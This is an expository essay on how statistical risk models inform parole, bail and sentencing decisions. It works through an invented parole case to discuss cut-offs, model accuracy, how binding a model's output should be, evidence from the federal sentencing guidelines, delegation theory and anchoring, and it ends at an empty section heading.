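# Algorithmic recommendations to human decision makers, from advice to tie-breaking votes to binding outputs

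## What a model can tell a decision maker, and how far it can bind

Banks, hospitals, courts and parole boards use statistical models to help decide whether to lend to people, hospitalise them, hold them in jail before trial or release them from prison early. A model takes recorded facts about a case and returns an estimate, usually of the chance that something bad will happen. A human official normally still makes the decision. How much the model changes that decision depends partly on its accuracy and partly on the institution, which chooses what form the estimate takes and what an official must do to depart from it. The institution can present the estimate as a number in the file or as advice to release or detain, count it as a vote, or let it settle the case.

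Much of the research comes from criminal justice, where the tools are common and researchers can check forecasts against later arrest records. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, cites a 2020 survey that found algorithms in use in every US state's criminal justice system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the field and concluded that most of the tools use classical statistics, in effect a weighted checklist of age, criminal record and similar items. They could identify only one machine-learning tool in use, the violence forecasts that Berk (2016) describes, which Pennsylvania's parole board members had available when they decided cases.

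### A parole panel with a model

The example from here on is an invented parole board. Two commissioners, Lowe and Marsh, hear the case of Carter, who has served twelve years of a sentence of ten years to life for armed robbery. They read the file, question Carter for two hours, and each vote to grant or deny release. Their decision is final if they agree, but if they split, the panel is deadlocked and the board needs another way to decide the case. The board also owns a model that uses only the file, not the hearing. It estimates a 22 percent probability that Carter would be arrested within three years of release.

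This set-up resembles real parole decisions. *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*, by Laqueur and Venancio, describes hearings of two to three hours in which the board asks whether the prisoner poses an unreasonable risk of danger to society and may consider any relevant and reliable information. In New York, parole panels have deadlocked. Staff shortages there at times left panels with two commissioners instead of three, according to a Vera Institute report cited by Laqueur and Copus (2022) in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*.

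### One score, two pieces of advice

The 22 percent is a prediction, an estimate for a single case. Somebody has to supply a rule, typically a cut-off, to turn it into a recommended action.

Suppose the board thinks that an arrest after release does harm *R*, and that keeping someone in prison who would have stayed out of trouble does harm *D*. If *p* is the probability of arrest, release is the less harmful choice when *p* × *R* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently when *p* is below *D* / (*D* + *R*). A board that counts the arrest as three times as bad as the needless imprisonment gets a cut-off of 25 percent, and its system recommends releasing Carter. A board that counts it as nine times as bad gets a cut-off of 10 percent, and its system recommends denial, using the same model and the same file.

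Kentucky's pretrial risk assessment gave defendants a point total, which officials classed as low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). A law that took effect in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14. Albright points out that this covered about 90 percent of cases, while judges had previously been that lenient in 32 percent. A cut-off of 4 would have matched judges' existing practice, and a cut-off of 2 would have been stricter. A defendant with 8 points gets the lenient recommendation under the legislature's rule but not under either alternative. The legislature made a policy decision when it chose 14, and statistical work on the score could not have settled it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the general point that choosing a threshold is a normative matter. Lowering it labels more harmless people as dangerous, and raising it misses more of the people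 who will reoffend.

For this reason researchers usually grade a risk tool with a measure that needs no cut-off, the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One systematic review of six pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. A tool in that range ranks such a pair correctly about two times in three, which is useful but modest. The arithmetic above also requires the 22 percent figure to be accurate, meaning that about 22 of every 100 people with Carter's score are arrested, and a tool can rank people well without meeting this requirement. Statisticians call this kind of accuracy calibration, and very few validation studies report it.

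### Private information, noise and bias

Lowe and Marsh will not always agree with the model, or with each other. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation helps explain why. They write the model's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded data, and the human's as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). The term *U* is private information, meaning relevant facts that the human can observe but the data leave out. They give the examples of an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. The term *ε* is noise, meaning anything that affects the judgement but is irrelevant to the case, such as fatigue or a striking but uninformative manner.

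*U* and *ε* are hard to tell apart in a hearing. When Carter pauses for a long time before answering a question about the victim, Lowe takes it for remorse and Marsh takes it for calculation. One of them may have learned something real about Carter, or neither may have. The argument for letting commissioners depart from a model rests on *U*, and the argument for restraining them rests largely on *ε*, so much of the evidence in this field comes from attempts to work out which of the two a human departure reflects.

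Noise in this sense is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. It can arise between people, as when Lowe would grant a case that Marsh would deny, or within one person who is harsher on some days than others. Bias is consistent error in one direction. If every commissioner on the board is too hard on prisoners from a particular city, they may agree perfectly and all be wrong. Adding a third commissioner to the panel would not correct that error.

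The outcome of a case can depend on which judges hear it. In *Statistical Precedent*, Copus (2020) reports an estimate from joint work with Ryan Hübert that at least 40 percent of civil cases in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, could have come out differently before a different panel between 1995 and 2013. Those decisions were not necessarily wrong, since either result may be defensible in a close case. Hong found a similar pattern in parole in a doctoral dissertation analysing the transcripts of 35,105 California hearings held between 2007 and 2019. Commissioners differ widely in how punitive they are, so a prisoner's chances depend on who hears the case.

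### Models that forecast outcomes

The model in Carter's case predicts outcomes. Its builders took people the board had released, looked up who was later arrested, and fitted a formula linking the recorded facts to the arrests. Laqueur and Copus did this for New York with 91 variables, including age, sentence, time served and arrest history. They ran several statistical methods, tested each on cases held back from its training, and combined them, weighting each by how well it had done.

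Parole boards have reason to want a model's help. Carroll, Wiener and colleagues, in *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*, studied 1,035 parole decisions in Pennsylvania and followed 838 released prisoners for a year. The board's predictions were virtually unrelated to what the parolees later did, and a simple actuarial device predicted their behavior better. The follow-up could cover only prisoners the board released, so it cannot show how well the board judged those it kept in prison.

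That gap also affects the models, and researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome that a model learns from, and only released people have one. In New York, 19,713 men had parole hearings between 2012 and 2015, but Laqueur and Copus could train their model on only 4,168 of them. Suppose commissioners denied some prisoners parole because of something alarming in the hearing that never reached the file. In the file, those prisoners look like others who were released and stayed out of trouble, so the model gives them the same low risk score, which is too low for them. The score can also be too high if the unrecorded information was reassuring.

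When judges differ in leniency, researchers can partly make up for the missing outcomes by fitting the model on people released by strict judges and testing it on the larger group released by lenient ones. But if even the most lenient judge grants only 40 percent of cases, the outcomes for the other 60 percent remain unknown. Laqueur and Copus did not know which commissioners had heard which case, so they instead tested their model on 6,784 prisoners who had been denied parole but had left prison when their sentences ended. The model predicted this group's overall arrests accurately but somewhat underestimated violent ones. They also used a rise in the board's release rate, from an average of 20 percent to 31 percent in 2017, which presumably freed some people whom the earlier board would have held. In that test, the model predicted violent arrests accurately and slightly underestimated the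 rest.

The problem was real in New York, but limited. Laqueur and Copus estimate that the board could have granted parole more than twice as often without raising the arrest rate, even if denied prisoners were twice as risky as predicted. That estimate accounts only for risk, though a parole board may lawfully weigh retribution and rehabilitation too. It also depends on arrest records, which partly reflect where police look for crime. Laqueur and Copus paid special attention to violent felonies partly because they expected policing to distort those records less.

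### Models that forecast decisions

Builders train a decision-predicting model on the board's past votes. Its output for Carter estimates how often commissioners would vote to grant a case like this one. It does not forecast what Carter will do after release.

The idea is older than machine learning. *Machines Finding Injustice* (Laqueur and Copus, 2020) traces it to early twentieth-century work on judging the quality of corn, and to a technique that the psychologist Robyn Dawes named "bootstrapping" in 1971, now usually called judgmental bootstrapping. The analyst collects an expert's past forecasts, regresses them on the information the expert had, and uses the fitted equation in place of the expert. The equation is often more accurate than the expert because it applies the expert's own weights more consistently. In parole, *Differences in Parole Decisions Associated with Decision-Makers*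 (Gottfredson and Ballard, 1966) had already used models of expected prison terms to study how decision makers differed.

Judgmental bootstrapping works badly when the expert relies on things that nobody wrote down. Laqueur and Copus therefore try to predict the judge's decisions without recovering the reasoning behind them. Their version, which they call "synthetic crowdsourcing", lets a machine-learning method use any variable that improves the prediction, whether or not a judge would have considered it. They leave out only what they have good reason to think is unrelated to the merits, such as the judge's identity, the time of day or the results of the preceding cases. They want to simulate a court in which every judge votes on every case many times, in different moods, and the total decides the case.

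Leaving out the judge's identity does more than it might seem to. Say that Carter's board has three commissioners who share the work equally, and that in cases like Carter's, Lowe votes to grant 40 percent of the time, Marsh 80 percent and a third commissioner, Quill, 90 percent. A model that included the commissioner's name would return one of those three figures, depending on who drew the case. A model without it can only return the average:

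P(grant | case) = ⅓ × 0.40 + ⅓ × 0.80 + ⅓ × 0.90 = 0.70

Carter's estimate is 70 percent whoever is sitting. The same averaging takes care of moods and time of day.

It works only if cases are assigned at random, or nearly so. If the board sent its violent cases to Lowe, the model's estimate for violent cases would include Lowe's severity, and so would its prediction for Carter under any commissioner. A similar error occurs if Lowe always sits at one prison and the data include the prison.

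Someone also has to decide which cases count as "cases like Carter's." Copus imagines an appeals judge who searches the court's records for the reversal rate in similar cases. A narrow search returns six cases, four of them reversals. When the judge drops one criterion, the search returns 231 cases, 21 of them reversals, and the estimated rate falls from two in three to one in eleven. It isn't obvious which search is better, because the narrow one returns too few cases to trust and the broad one includes cases that may differ in ways that matter. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 types of case, so even a large archive will have few cases of many types. A machine-learning method tries many combinations of features, uses cases of one type to help estimate the rate for others, and keeps whatever best predicts decisions it was not fitted on.

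A commissioner can interpret the resulting number using three types of case that Laqueur and Copus describe, in which litigants win 90, 10 and 50 percent of the time. In a 90 percent case, a loss probably has more to do with a harsh judge or a bad day than with the merits. In a 50 percent case, the judges disagree, so the prediction reflects no consensus. Carter's 70 percent falls between these two cases. Most votes would be to grant, but a denial would not be surprising.

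The justification for following the crowd is Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, provided that the members are right more often than not and vote independently. These conditions matter a great deal here because averaging cancels random errors but not shared bias. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* raises this objection to models trained on past sentences, which have a serious problem if actual sentencing differs from the sentencing we ought to want. A model that averages the decisions of an unduly harsh board will be consistently too harsh. Averaging also loses private information, since the data don't record whatever Lowe noticed about one prisoner in one hearing.

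But models that predict decisions have two practical advantages. Every case that reaches a decision has a label, so selective labels are not a problem. The models also work for questions that no later event settles, such as whether a contract was breached or a workplace was hostile. *Predicting Proportionality (2018)* argues for such a model in sentencing, where it would predict what sentence a judge in that jurisdiction would regard as proportionate.

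Carter now has two numbers, a 22 percent chance of arrest and a 70 percent chance of a vote to grant, but neither is yet a recommendation. If the board adopts the 10 percent cut-off for risk and a simple majority rule for predicted votes, Lowe and Marsh will receive a recommendation to deny from the risk model and a recommendation to grant from the vote model.

### How far the output binds

Albright places the possible designs on a spectrum with four points: no algorithmic information, a prediction alone, a prediction with a recommendation, and a rule under which the algorithm's output determines the result. The spectrum is useful for reading the research because studies that look alike often compare different points on it. Work showing that an algorithm could outperform judges compares the two ends. Most field studies compare no algorithm with one of the two middle designs, and often cannot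 separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the recommendation. Albright's study is unusual in comparing the two middle designs with each other.

Real institutions have more than four options. A board can require commissioners to give reasons when they override a recommendation. It can give the model a vote, perhaps only a tie-breaking vote that counts when Lowe and Marsh split. Or it can use review by exception, in which the first decision stands unless a test flags the case for a second look. The first decision may be the model's. It may also be the panel's, with the model used to find outliers, as Laqueur and Copus propose.

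| Design | When the commissioners see the output | What a departure costs them | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | Never | Nothing to depart from | The panel |
| Prediction | Usually before voting | Nothing formal | The panel |
| Recommendation | Usually before voting | Nothing formal, but perhaps blame if the case goes badly | The panel |
| Recommendation with a duty to give reasons | Before voting | A spoken phrase, a written explanation or a supervisor's signature | The panel |
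| Tie-breaking vote | Possibly not until both have voted | Nothing, so long as they agree with each other | The panel if united; the model's vote if not |
| Review by exception | Often after the first decision | A second look at the case | The reviewer, in the cases picked out |
| Rule | Makes no difference | No departure possible | Whoever set the cut-off |

With these additions the single line no longer works, because "how binding" combines the three things in the table's last three columns, which can vary separately. A tie-breaking vote is final when it applies, but if Lowe and Marsh split in eight hearings out of a hundred, it decides only those eight cases. If the board keeps the output sealed until both have voted, the output has no direct influence on how they judge the other ninety-two. A recommendation that the commissioners read before the hearing formally decides nothing, but it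 could still influence their judgment in all hundred.

A recommendation that is easy to override can still influence decisions. In Kentucky, a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the pretrial officer over the phone, such as "flight risk". Yet Albright estimates that the recommendation, apart from the risk score behind it, raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off.

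## The trade-off between discretion and consistency

Judges in Kentucky kept the power to decide, but the recommendation changed many of their decisions, so it had partial weight. In a simple model of the trade-off, this weight is λ (lambda), and the final decision is (1 − λ) times the human's judgement plus λ times the algorithm's. When λ = 0, the human ignores the algorithm or never sees its output, and when λ = 1, the output is binding.

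An institution rarely sets λ directly. It picks a design, such as advice with a duty to give reasons, and the weight then depends on how people respond to that design. The formula also fits advice better than it fits a tie-breaking vote, which has no weight in most cases and complete weight in a few. But the formula still shows what a board gives up at each end of the range.

### Finding the best weight

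Suppose that Carter's board sets a release date instead of voting yes or no, and that there is a right number of months for Carter still to serve. A commissioner who has read the file and held the hearing knows everything relevant but adds noise to the decision. The model adds no noise, but it misses the right number because it lacks the private information from the hearing and its formula fits even the recorded facts imperfectly.

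Let *N* be the variance of the human noise, *V* the variance of the private information that the model lacks, and *E* the variance of the model's remaining error. Variance is the average squared size of an error, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in months again. If the three errors are independent and each averages zero, the mean squared error of the final decision is:

(1 − λ)²*N* + λ²(*V* + *E*)

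The first term shrinks as λ rises and the second grows. Their sum is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − λ)*N* + 2λ(*V* + *E*), equals zero, which gives:

best λ = *N* / (*N* + *V* + *E*)

If the standard deviations are 12 months for human noise, 6 for the missing private information and 4 for model error, then *N* is 144, *V* is 36, *E* is 16, and the best λ is 144/196, or about 0.73. The last column of the table gives the typical gap between two commissioners deciding the same case, which is (1 − λ) × 12 × √2.

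| Weight on the model (λ) | Mean squared error | Typical error, in months | Typical gap between two commissioners, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144 | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.73 | 38 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 52 | 7.2 | 0 |

With these numbers, a binding model is much better than an unaided commissioner, but it is not the most accurate option. Raising λ from 0.73 to 1 removes the last few months of disagreement but makes the decisions worse, because it also discards what the commissioners learned in the hearing. Suppose the right answer for Carter is 30 months. Lowe, on a harsh day, says 42. The model gives 24, because something that counted against Carter came out only in the hearing. A weight of 0.73 on the model gives about 29 months, which is closer to 30 than either figure.

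The best weight depends as much on the people as on the model. If the commissioners' noise had a standard deviation of 5 months instead of 12, the best λ would drop to 0.32, and making the same model binding would raise the mean squared error from 25 to 52. Improving the model has a limited effect on the weight. With the noise at 12 months, even a model that used the recorded facts perfectly (*E* = 0) would have a best λ of only 0.8, because it would lack the private information.

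### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that errors average zero, so it leaves out bias. Suppose the commissioners and the model are both six months too harsh, as they might be if the builders had trained the model to predict the board's past decisions. Every figure in the mean squared error column then rises by 36, and the best λ stays at 0.73. Raising λ would bring the commissioners' dates closer together but leave them six months too late on average. If only the commissioners were biased, *N* would in effect grow from 144 to 180 and the best λ would rise to 0.78.

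Squared error also treats six months too many in prison as exactly as bad as six months too few, which few boards would accept. A board that worries more about a new robbery than about six unnecessary months in prison will want a later release date, and it can't get one by changing λ.

The assumption that there is a right number is harder to defend. According to *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?* (Donohue, 2019), legislatures and the public want a sentence to punish in proportion to the wrong, deter, protect the public and rehabilitate. These aims only occasionally support the same sentence. If Lowe cares most about what armed robbery deserves and Marsh about future danger, they disagree because they have different aims, not because of random error in pursuing the same one. Giving weight to a risk model would settle part of that disagreement in Marsh's favour, and the board might describe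 the result as consistency.

Finally, Lowe's errors have to be independent of the model's. If Lowe reads the model's figure before forming a view, Lowe's errors may partly match the model's as a result.

### The guidelines before and after Booker

American federal courts provide the main natural experiment on λ. In 2005 the Supreme Court changed how far the federal sentencing guidelines bound judges but left the guidelines' formula in place. A commission wrote the formula, and nobody fitted it to outcomes or past cases to forecast anything, although the commission justified counting a criminal record partly as a sign of future crime. The experiment is therefore evidence about binding judges to a formula, not about whether a predictive model would give them good advice.

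Under the sentencing guidelines described in Yang (2013), *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, a judge places the crime at one of 43 offence levels. The judge starts from a base level, such as 4 for trespass or 32 for kidnapping, and adjusts it for facts such as a firearm or an admission of responsibility. The defendant's record puts them in one of six criminal history categories. The level and the category together give a range in months whose top exceeds its bottom by six months or 25 percent, whichever is greater. Judges could choose freely inside the range. To go outside it, they had to find an unusual circumstance and justify the departure to an appeals court.

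Congress wanted the federal sentencing guidelines, which applied to crimes committed after November 1987, to reduce differences between judges' sentences. They seem to have done so modestly. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*, found that the judge's identity accounted for 2.32 percent of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24 percent in 1994–95. By another estimate that Yang quotes, the expected difference between two judges fell from 17 percent of the sentence to 11 percent.

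In *United States v. Booker* the Supreme Court held that mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because they made sentences depend on facts found by judges. As a remedy, the Court made the guidelines "effectively advisory". This lowered λ, but judges still had to calculate the range and take it into account. Two decisions in December 2007 lowered λ further, though not to zero. *Gall* required appeals courts to defer to judges who went outside the range, and *Kimbrough* allowed judges to depart because they disagreed with the commission's policy.

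Ryan Scott published the first study of what followed, using 2,262 cases from ten judges who served continuously in Boston from 2001 to 2008. According to Yang's summary, the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled, and the average gap between lenient and harsh judges grew to more than two years in cases with no mandatory minimum. Some judges continued to sentence below the range in about 16 percent of cases, while others raised their rate to as much as 53 percent. Yang objects that Boston saw a larger increase than the average court, and that several of Scott's statistical models were not significant, which Scott had partly acknowledged.

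Yang's own study was national, linking 636,063 cases from 2000 to 2009 to the judges who decided them. Most federal courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges in the same courthouse should get similar cases, and lasting differences in their sentences should come from the judges. To check that assignment was random, Yang tested whether defendants' sex, age, race, schooling and number of dependants differed from judge to judge, and dropped the courthouses where they did. That left 270,334 cases in 163 courthouses.

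The table gives Yang's estimates of the effect of being assigned a judge one standard deviation from the courthouse average. The estimates for sentence length show how many more months a harsher judge imposed. Those for departures show how much more likely, in percentage points, a more lenient judge was to go below the range without a prosecutor's request to reward the defendant's cooperation.

| Period | Legal force of the guidelines | Sentence length, all cases | Sentence length, no mandatory minimum charged | Departures below the range |
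|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 – April 2003 | Mandatory, with deferential appeals | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 – January 2005 | Mandatory, with strict appeals | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points |
| January 2005 – November 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points |
| December 2007 – September 2009 | Advisory, with deferential appeals | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points |

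Yang's main finding is that disparities doubled, from 2.6 months to 5.3. But about half of that rise came before *Booker*, in a period when Congress had just made departures harder. *Booker* cannot have caused that half, and under the theory that tighter rules bring judges together, disparities should have fallen in that period. In cases without a mandatory minimum, Yang found no significant change between the second period and the last. The departures column fits the theory much better. Differences between judges narrowed when Congress tightened appeals, widened after *Booker*, and widened again after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. So there is stronger evidence that legal force affects differences in how judges use departures than that it affects differences in the sentences they impose.

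There was also no control group, because *Booker* applied to every federal judge on the same day. Anything else that changed around 2005 could have contributed, including prosecutors' decisions about whether to bring charges that carry a mandatory minimum. Leaving out cases with such charges cuts Yang's sentence-length estimates by about a fifth to a half, depending on the period. In the 2014 journal version, which covers almost 400,000 defendants, Yang concluded that prosecutors appear to bring these charges selectively, depending on which judge has the case. Similarly, if a parole board bound its commissioners to a model, some of their discretion could pass to whoever fills in the file.

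A 2012 report by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, also covered all 94 federal districts and concluded that outcomes increasingly depended on the judge. Yang called this evidence only suggestive, because the commission had not adjusted for differences in caseload and not every district assigns cases at random. The commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) dealt with part of the problem by comparing judges within the same city. It used 143,589 cases from 413 judges in 30 cities, leaving out cases where a mandatory minimum overrode the guidelines or where the judge had reduced the sentence because the defendant helped prosecutors. For each judge, the commission calculated the average percentage difference between the sentence and the bottom of the guideline range, then compared it with the city's average.

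The U.S. Sentencing Commission reported that the average gap between a city's harshest and most lenient judges grew from 18.2 percentage points in 2005–07 to 23.7 in 2007–11 and 27.6 in 2011–17. The standard deviation rose from 5.8 to 7.7 to 8.3. Judges thus continued to move apart for years under an advisory system, although the figures cannot isolate the effect of *Booker* itself because all three periods came after the decision. One possible reason for the growing gap is turnover. Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never sentenced under mandatory guidelines, were more likely to depart from them than colleagues appointed earlier.

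A later study, *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, from the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC) at Syracuse University, compared 873 judges in 159 courthouses from 2016 to 2020. In half of the courthouses, the highest and lowest median sentences of individual judges were at least 16 months apart. In Philadelphia, which had 23 judges, the medians ranged from 0 to 64 months. These gaps tend to be larger in courthouses with more judges. TRAC cautions that a difference between judges is not by itself an unwarranted disparity.

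Researchers also disagree about whether discretion increased racial bias. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, estimated that after *Booker*, Black defendants were sentenced to two months more than comparable white defendants, about 4 percent of an average sentence. *Why Judges Matter at Sentencing* quotes the commission's estimates that Black men's sentences were 15.2 percent longer than white men's in the period after *Booker* and 19.5 percent in the period after *Gall*. But Yang's 2013 paper cites work by Ulmer and colleagues, who found no significant change in the racial gap in sentence length, and by Fischman and Schanzenbach, who attributed recent increases mainly to mandatory minimums.

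None of these studies could measure accuracy, because nobody knows the right sentence. In the formula's terms, they estimate how the last column of the first table changes with λ, but not how the error columns change. Disparity may have grown while sentences improved. Many of those involved believed the trade-off was worthwhile. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75 percent of federal trial judges said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3 percent preferred the mandatory one, though they were being asked about their own power. Baron-Evans and Stith (2012), in *Booker Rules*, defended the advisory system at length and rejected disparity as a reason for Congress to "fix" it.

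### Individual justice and the luck of the draw

Supporters of discretion argue that courts should sentence each defendant as an individual rather than as a member of a category. *Rita, Gall and Kimbrough*, a paper on the federal defenders' website, accuses the Sentencing Commission of pursuing "mindless uniformity" and welcomes the Supreme Court's aim to "consider every convicted person as an individual". Donohue describes sentencing as a moment of moral judgement between the judge and the defendant, and thinks the mandatory guidelines were criticised so heavily because they acted as a "master" over judges.

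Uniform rules can also be unfair in a way that disparity statistics do not measure. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1991 that mandatory minimums produced disparity because they gave the same sentence to people with different degrees of guilt and different records. A court that gave everyone five years would show no disparity between judges. If most of what matters about a defendant is missing from the file, *V* is large and the formula gives a low λ.

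The reply is that much of the variation in decisions is unrelated to the features of the case. Laqueur and Copus cite research suggesting that the result of a football game, the time of day and the outcome of the preceding case can all affect legal decisions. They also point to large differences in how often individual officials grant asylum or disability benefits.

Two kinds of evidence support this reply, and neither requires knowing the right sentence for a defendant. The first comes from giving several judges the same case file. In a 1974 study of federal judges in New York and neighbouring states, which Yang describes, one judge gave a defendant three years and another gave the same defendant twenty. The judges had identical reports, so neither had private information. The second comes from assigning cases to judges at random. A judge may be harsh with one defendant because of something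 in that defendant's manner, but over hundreds of randomly assigned cases, every judge in a courthouse should see about the same mix of defendants. If one judge's average sentence is still five months longer, differences between defendants cannot explain it.

Yang found that judges appointed by Democratic presidents gave shorter sentences than those appointed by Republicans, and that female judges gave shorter sentences than male judges. Some of that difference probably reflects sincere disagreement about what punishment is for, rather than carelessness. A defender of discretion can call this disagreement legitimate, but which philosophy a defendant gets still depends on chance.

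Comparing averages also misses disagreement over individual cases. Two judges with the same average may disagree about every defendant, one being hard on fraud and the other on drugs, so such comparisons probably understate noise. They also don't measure how well judges use private information within their own caseloads, which is what the argument for discretion depends on. To measure that, researchers have to follow what happens when people overrule a recommendation. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) did this in *Discretion in Hiring* and found that managers who hired against test results ended up with worse employees.

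### When to leave an agent free and when to cap departures

The weighting formula assumes that commissioners share the board's goals but make mistakes in pursuing them. Economists who study delegation instead consider a principal, here the board, that must rely on an agent, here a commissioner, who knows more about each case but has a somewhat different goal. The board wastes the commissioner's knowledge if it decides everything itself, but if it gives the commissioner discretion, the decisions will also reflect the commissioner's preferences.

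Bengt Holmström laid the foundations of this theory in the late 1970s and 1980s. In his approach, the principal sets limits in advance and lets the agent choose anything within them, rather than paying for good decisions or checking each one. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), a reading list on the subject, summarises two of his results: under certain conditions the best set of permitted choices is a single interval, and the agent should get more room as the two parties' preferences converge. The federal guideline range was such an interval. A judge could use private information to choose between 100 months and 125, but needed a special justification for 140.

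A version of Carter's case shows where a limit should go. Suppose commissioners always want prisoners to serve six months more than the board would want if it knew what they know. Across cases, the term a commissioner prefers is equally likely to fall anywhere from 12 to 72 months. The board has three options:

- It can give every prisoner the same term. The best single figure is 36 months, and the mean squared error is 300.
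- It can leave commissioners free. They are then six months too harsh every time, and the mean squared error is 36.
- It can set a cap and leave them free below it. The best cap is 60 months, and the mean squared error is about 31.

The cap should be 60 months because, in the cases it affects, commissioners would otherwise choose terms between 60 and 72 months, averaging 66, and the board would want six months less. These figures rescale an example that Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives on a scale from 0 to 1, where a bias of 0.1 produces a cap at 0.8. Doubling the bias to 12 months would lower the cap to 48. Even without a cap, letting commissioners choose would work better than a single fixed term until their bias reached about 17 months, because in this example they know so much that the board doesn't.

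A board can sometimes do better by permitting only specific terms than by setting a cap. Suppose there are two equally common types of case, in which commissioners want 42 and 72 months and the board wants 36 and 66. If the board permits only 36 and 66, commissioners will pick the nearer term each time, which is the one the board wants. No cap can do this, because one high enough to allow 66 also allows 42. Jia uses the same kind of example to show that the best limit depends on the mix of cases, which a principal may not know. Jia proves that a principal who knows only the average case does best by drawing the cap at random and announcing it before the agent chooses, but concedes that literal lotteries over legal caps are uncommon.

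Adding an algorithm complicates the decision to delegate. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) analyses a biased agent who has private information and also sees an algorithm's prediction. In some conditions the principal does best to remove the agent from the decision, and in others to give the agent no algorithmic help. Even when the principal should delegate, the best algorithm may provide less information than it could, because a biased agent can use the extra information to pursue the wrong goal.

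All of these limits apply to one case at a time. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2021) studies a limit on a whole group of decisions. A firm has test scores for its job applicants, and a manager interviews them. The manager learns things that the test misses, but also has favourites. Under some conditions, the firm's best contract lets the manager hire anyone, so long as the average test score of those hired is high enough. A manager who is convinced that a low scorer is excellent can hire that person and offset the low score by also hiring high scorers.

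In an example in Frankel's supplement, a firm hires a third of its applicants, whose quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Hiring on test scores alone gives an average quality of 0.488, and leaving everything to the manager gives 0.486. The best contract gives 0.591, about a fifth better than either, though far below the 1.091 the firm would get if it could see quality directly. Frankel chose the numbers partly so that limited discretion would do considerably better than both extremes, so the size of the gain doesn't predict what real firms would gain. The rule also works well only with a reasonable number of decisions. In simulations with a floor that adjusted to the applicants' scores, it captured 72 percent of the possible gain when the manager hired 4 people out of 12, and 96 percent with 32 out of 96. The firm should give the test less weight when it is less informative,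 and more when the manager is more biased.

A parole board could copy the idea by letting each commissioner release whomever they liked, provided that the average predicted risk of the people they released stayed under a ceiling. Nobody would have to review individual overrides, and commissioners would have a reason to save their overrides for the cases where they were surest. But the firm in Frankel's model compares all its applicants at once, while a parole board hears prisoners one after another. A commissioner might have to deny Carter release after reaching the ceiling by releasing riskier prisoners earlier in the month.

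## The score as an anchor

The least binding option for Carter's board is to print the model's 22 percent in the file and let Lowe and Marsh use it as they see fit. No rule then sets the weight λ. It depends on how much the number influences the commissioners, and they may not know that themselves.

Psychologists measure this movement by asking people for an estimate, showing them some advice and asking again:

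weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose Lowe leaves the hearing thinking that Carter has a 40 percent chance of being arrested, then sees the model's estimate of 22 percent and settles on 31 percent. The weight on advice, which is λ measured for one person in one case, is (31 − 40) / (22 − 40), or 0.5.

The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If Lowe had started at 23 and ended at 20, the weight would be 3, which means very little. The measure also requires a first estimate, which a board never gets if it puts the score on page one of the file. In that situation, researchers show different numbers to different groups and calculate an anchoring index, which is the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the difference between the numbers they saw.

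### Updating, anchoring and automation bias

A weight of 0.5 can be correct. If Lowe's errors and the model's are independent and equally large, moving exactly halfway to the score is right. With the error figures from the release-date example, where the best λ was 0.73, a commissioner who moved only halfway would be using the model too little. In rational updating, the estimate moves because the score is informative, and it moves further when the score is more reliable.

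Anchoring is the pull of a number on a person's judgment, regardless of whether the number is informative. The cleanest demonstrations use numbers irrelevant to the question. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The typical answer was 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. The average sentence was five months after a low roll and eight months after a high one.

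Automation bias is a failure to look for information beyond the machine's output. A commissioner who treats the 22 percent as the answer may not ask Carter about what the file leaves out. This does harm when the machine is wrong and the person would have been right without it.

A risk score carries information, unlike a roll of the dice, so people who move towards it could be either anchoring or updating on evidence. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the score the same and changing whether people see it before or after the hearing. A perfectly rational commissioner should reach the same estimate in either order, but an anchored one may count the score twice. Suppose Lowe would estimate 40 percent from the hearing alone. Reading the model's score of 22 percent first might lower what Lowe believes is an independent estimate to 31. If Lowe then averages 31 with 22, intending to give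 the model half the weight, the result is 26.5, which gives the model a weight of 0.75.

To detect automation bias, researchers need a group that judges the same cases without the machine, and they must look separately at the cases where the machine was wrong. Even then, some extra errors in those cases are expected with any imperfect tool, and they are acceptable if the tool prevents more errors elsewhere.

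### Changing the displayed score

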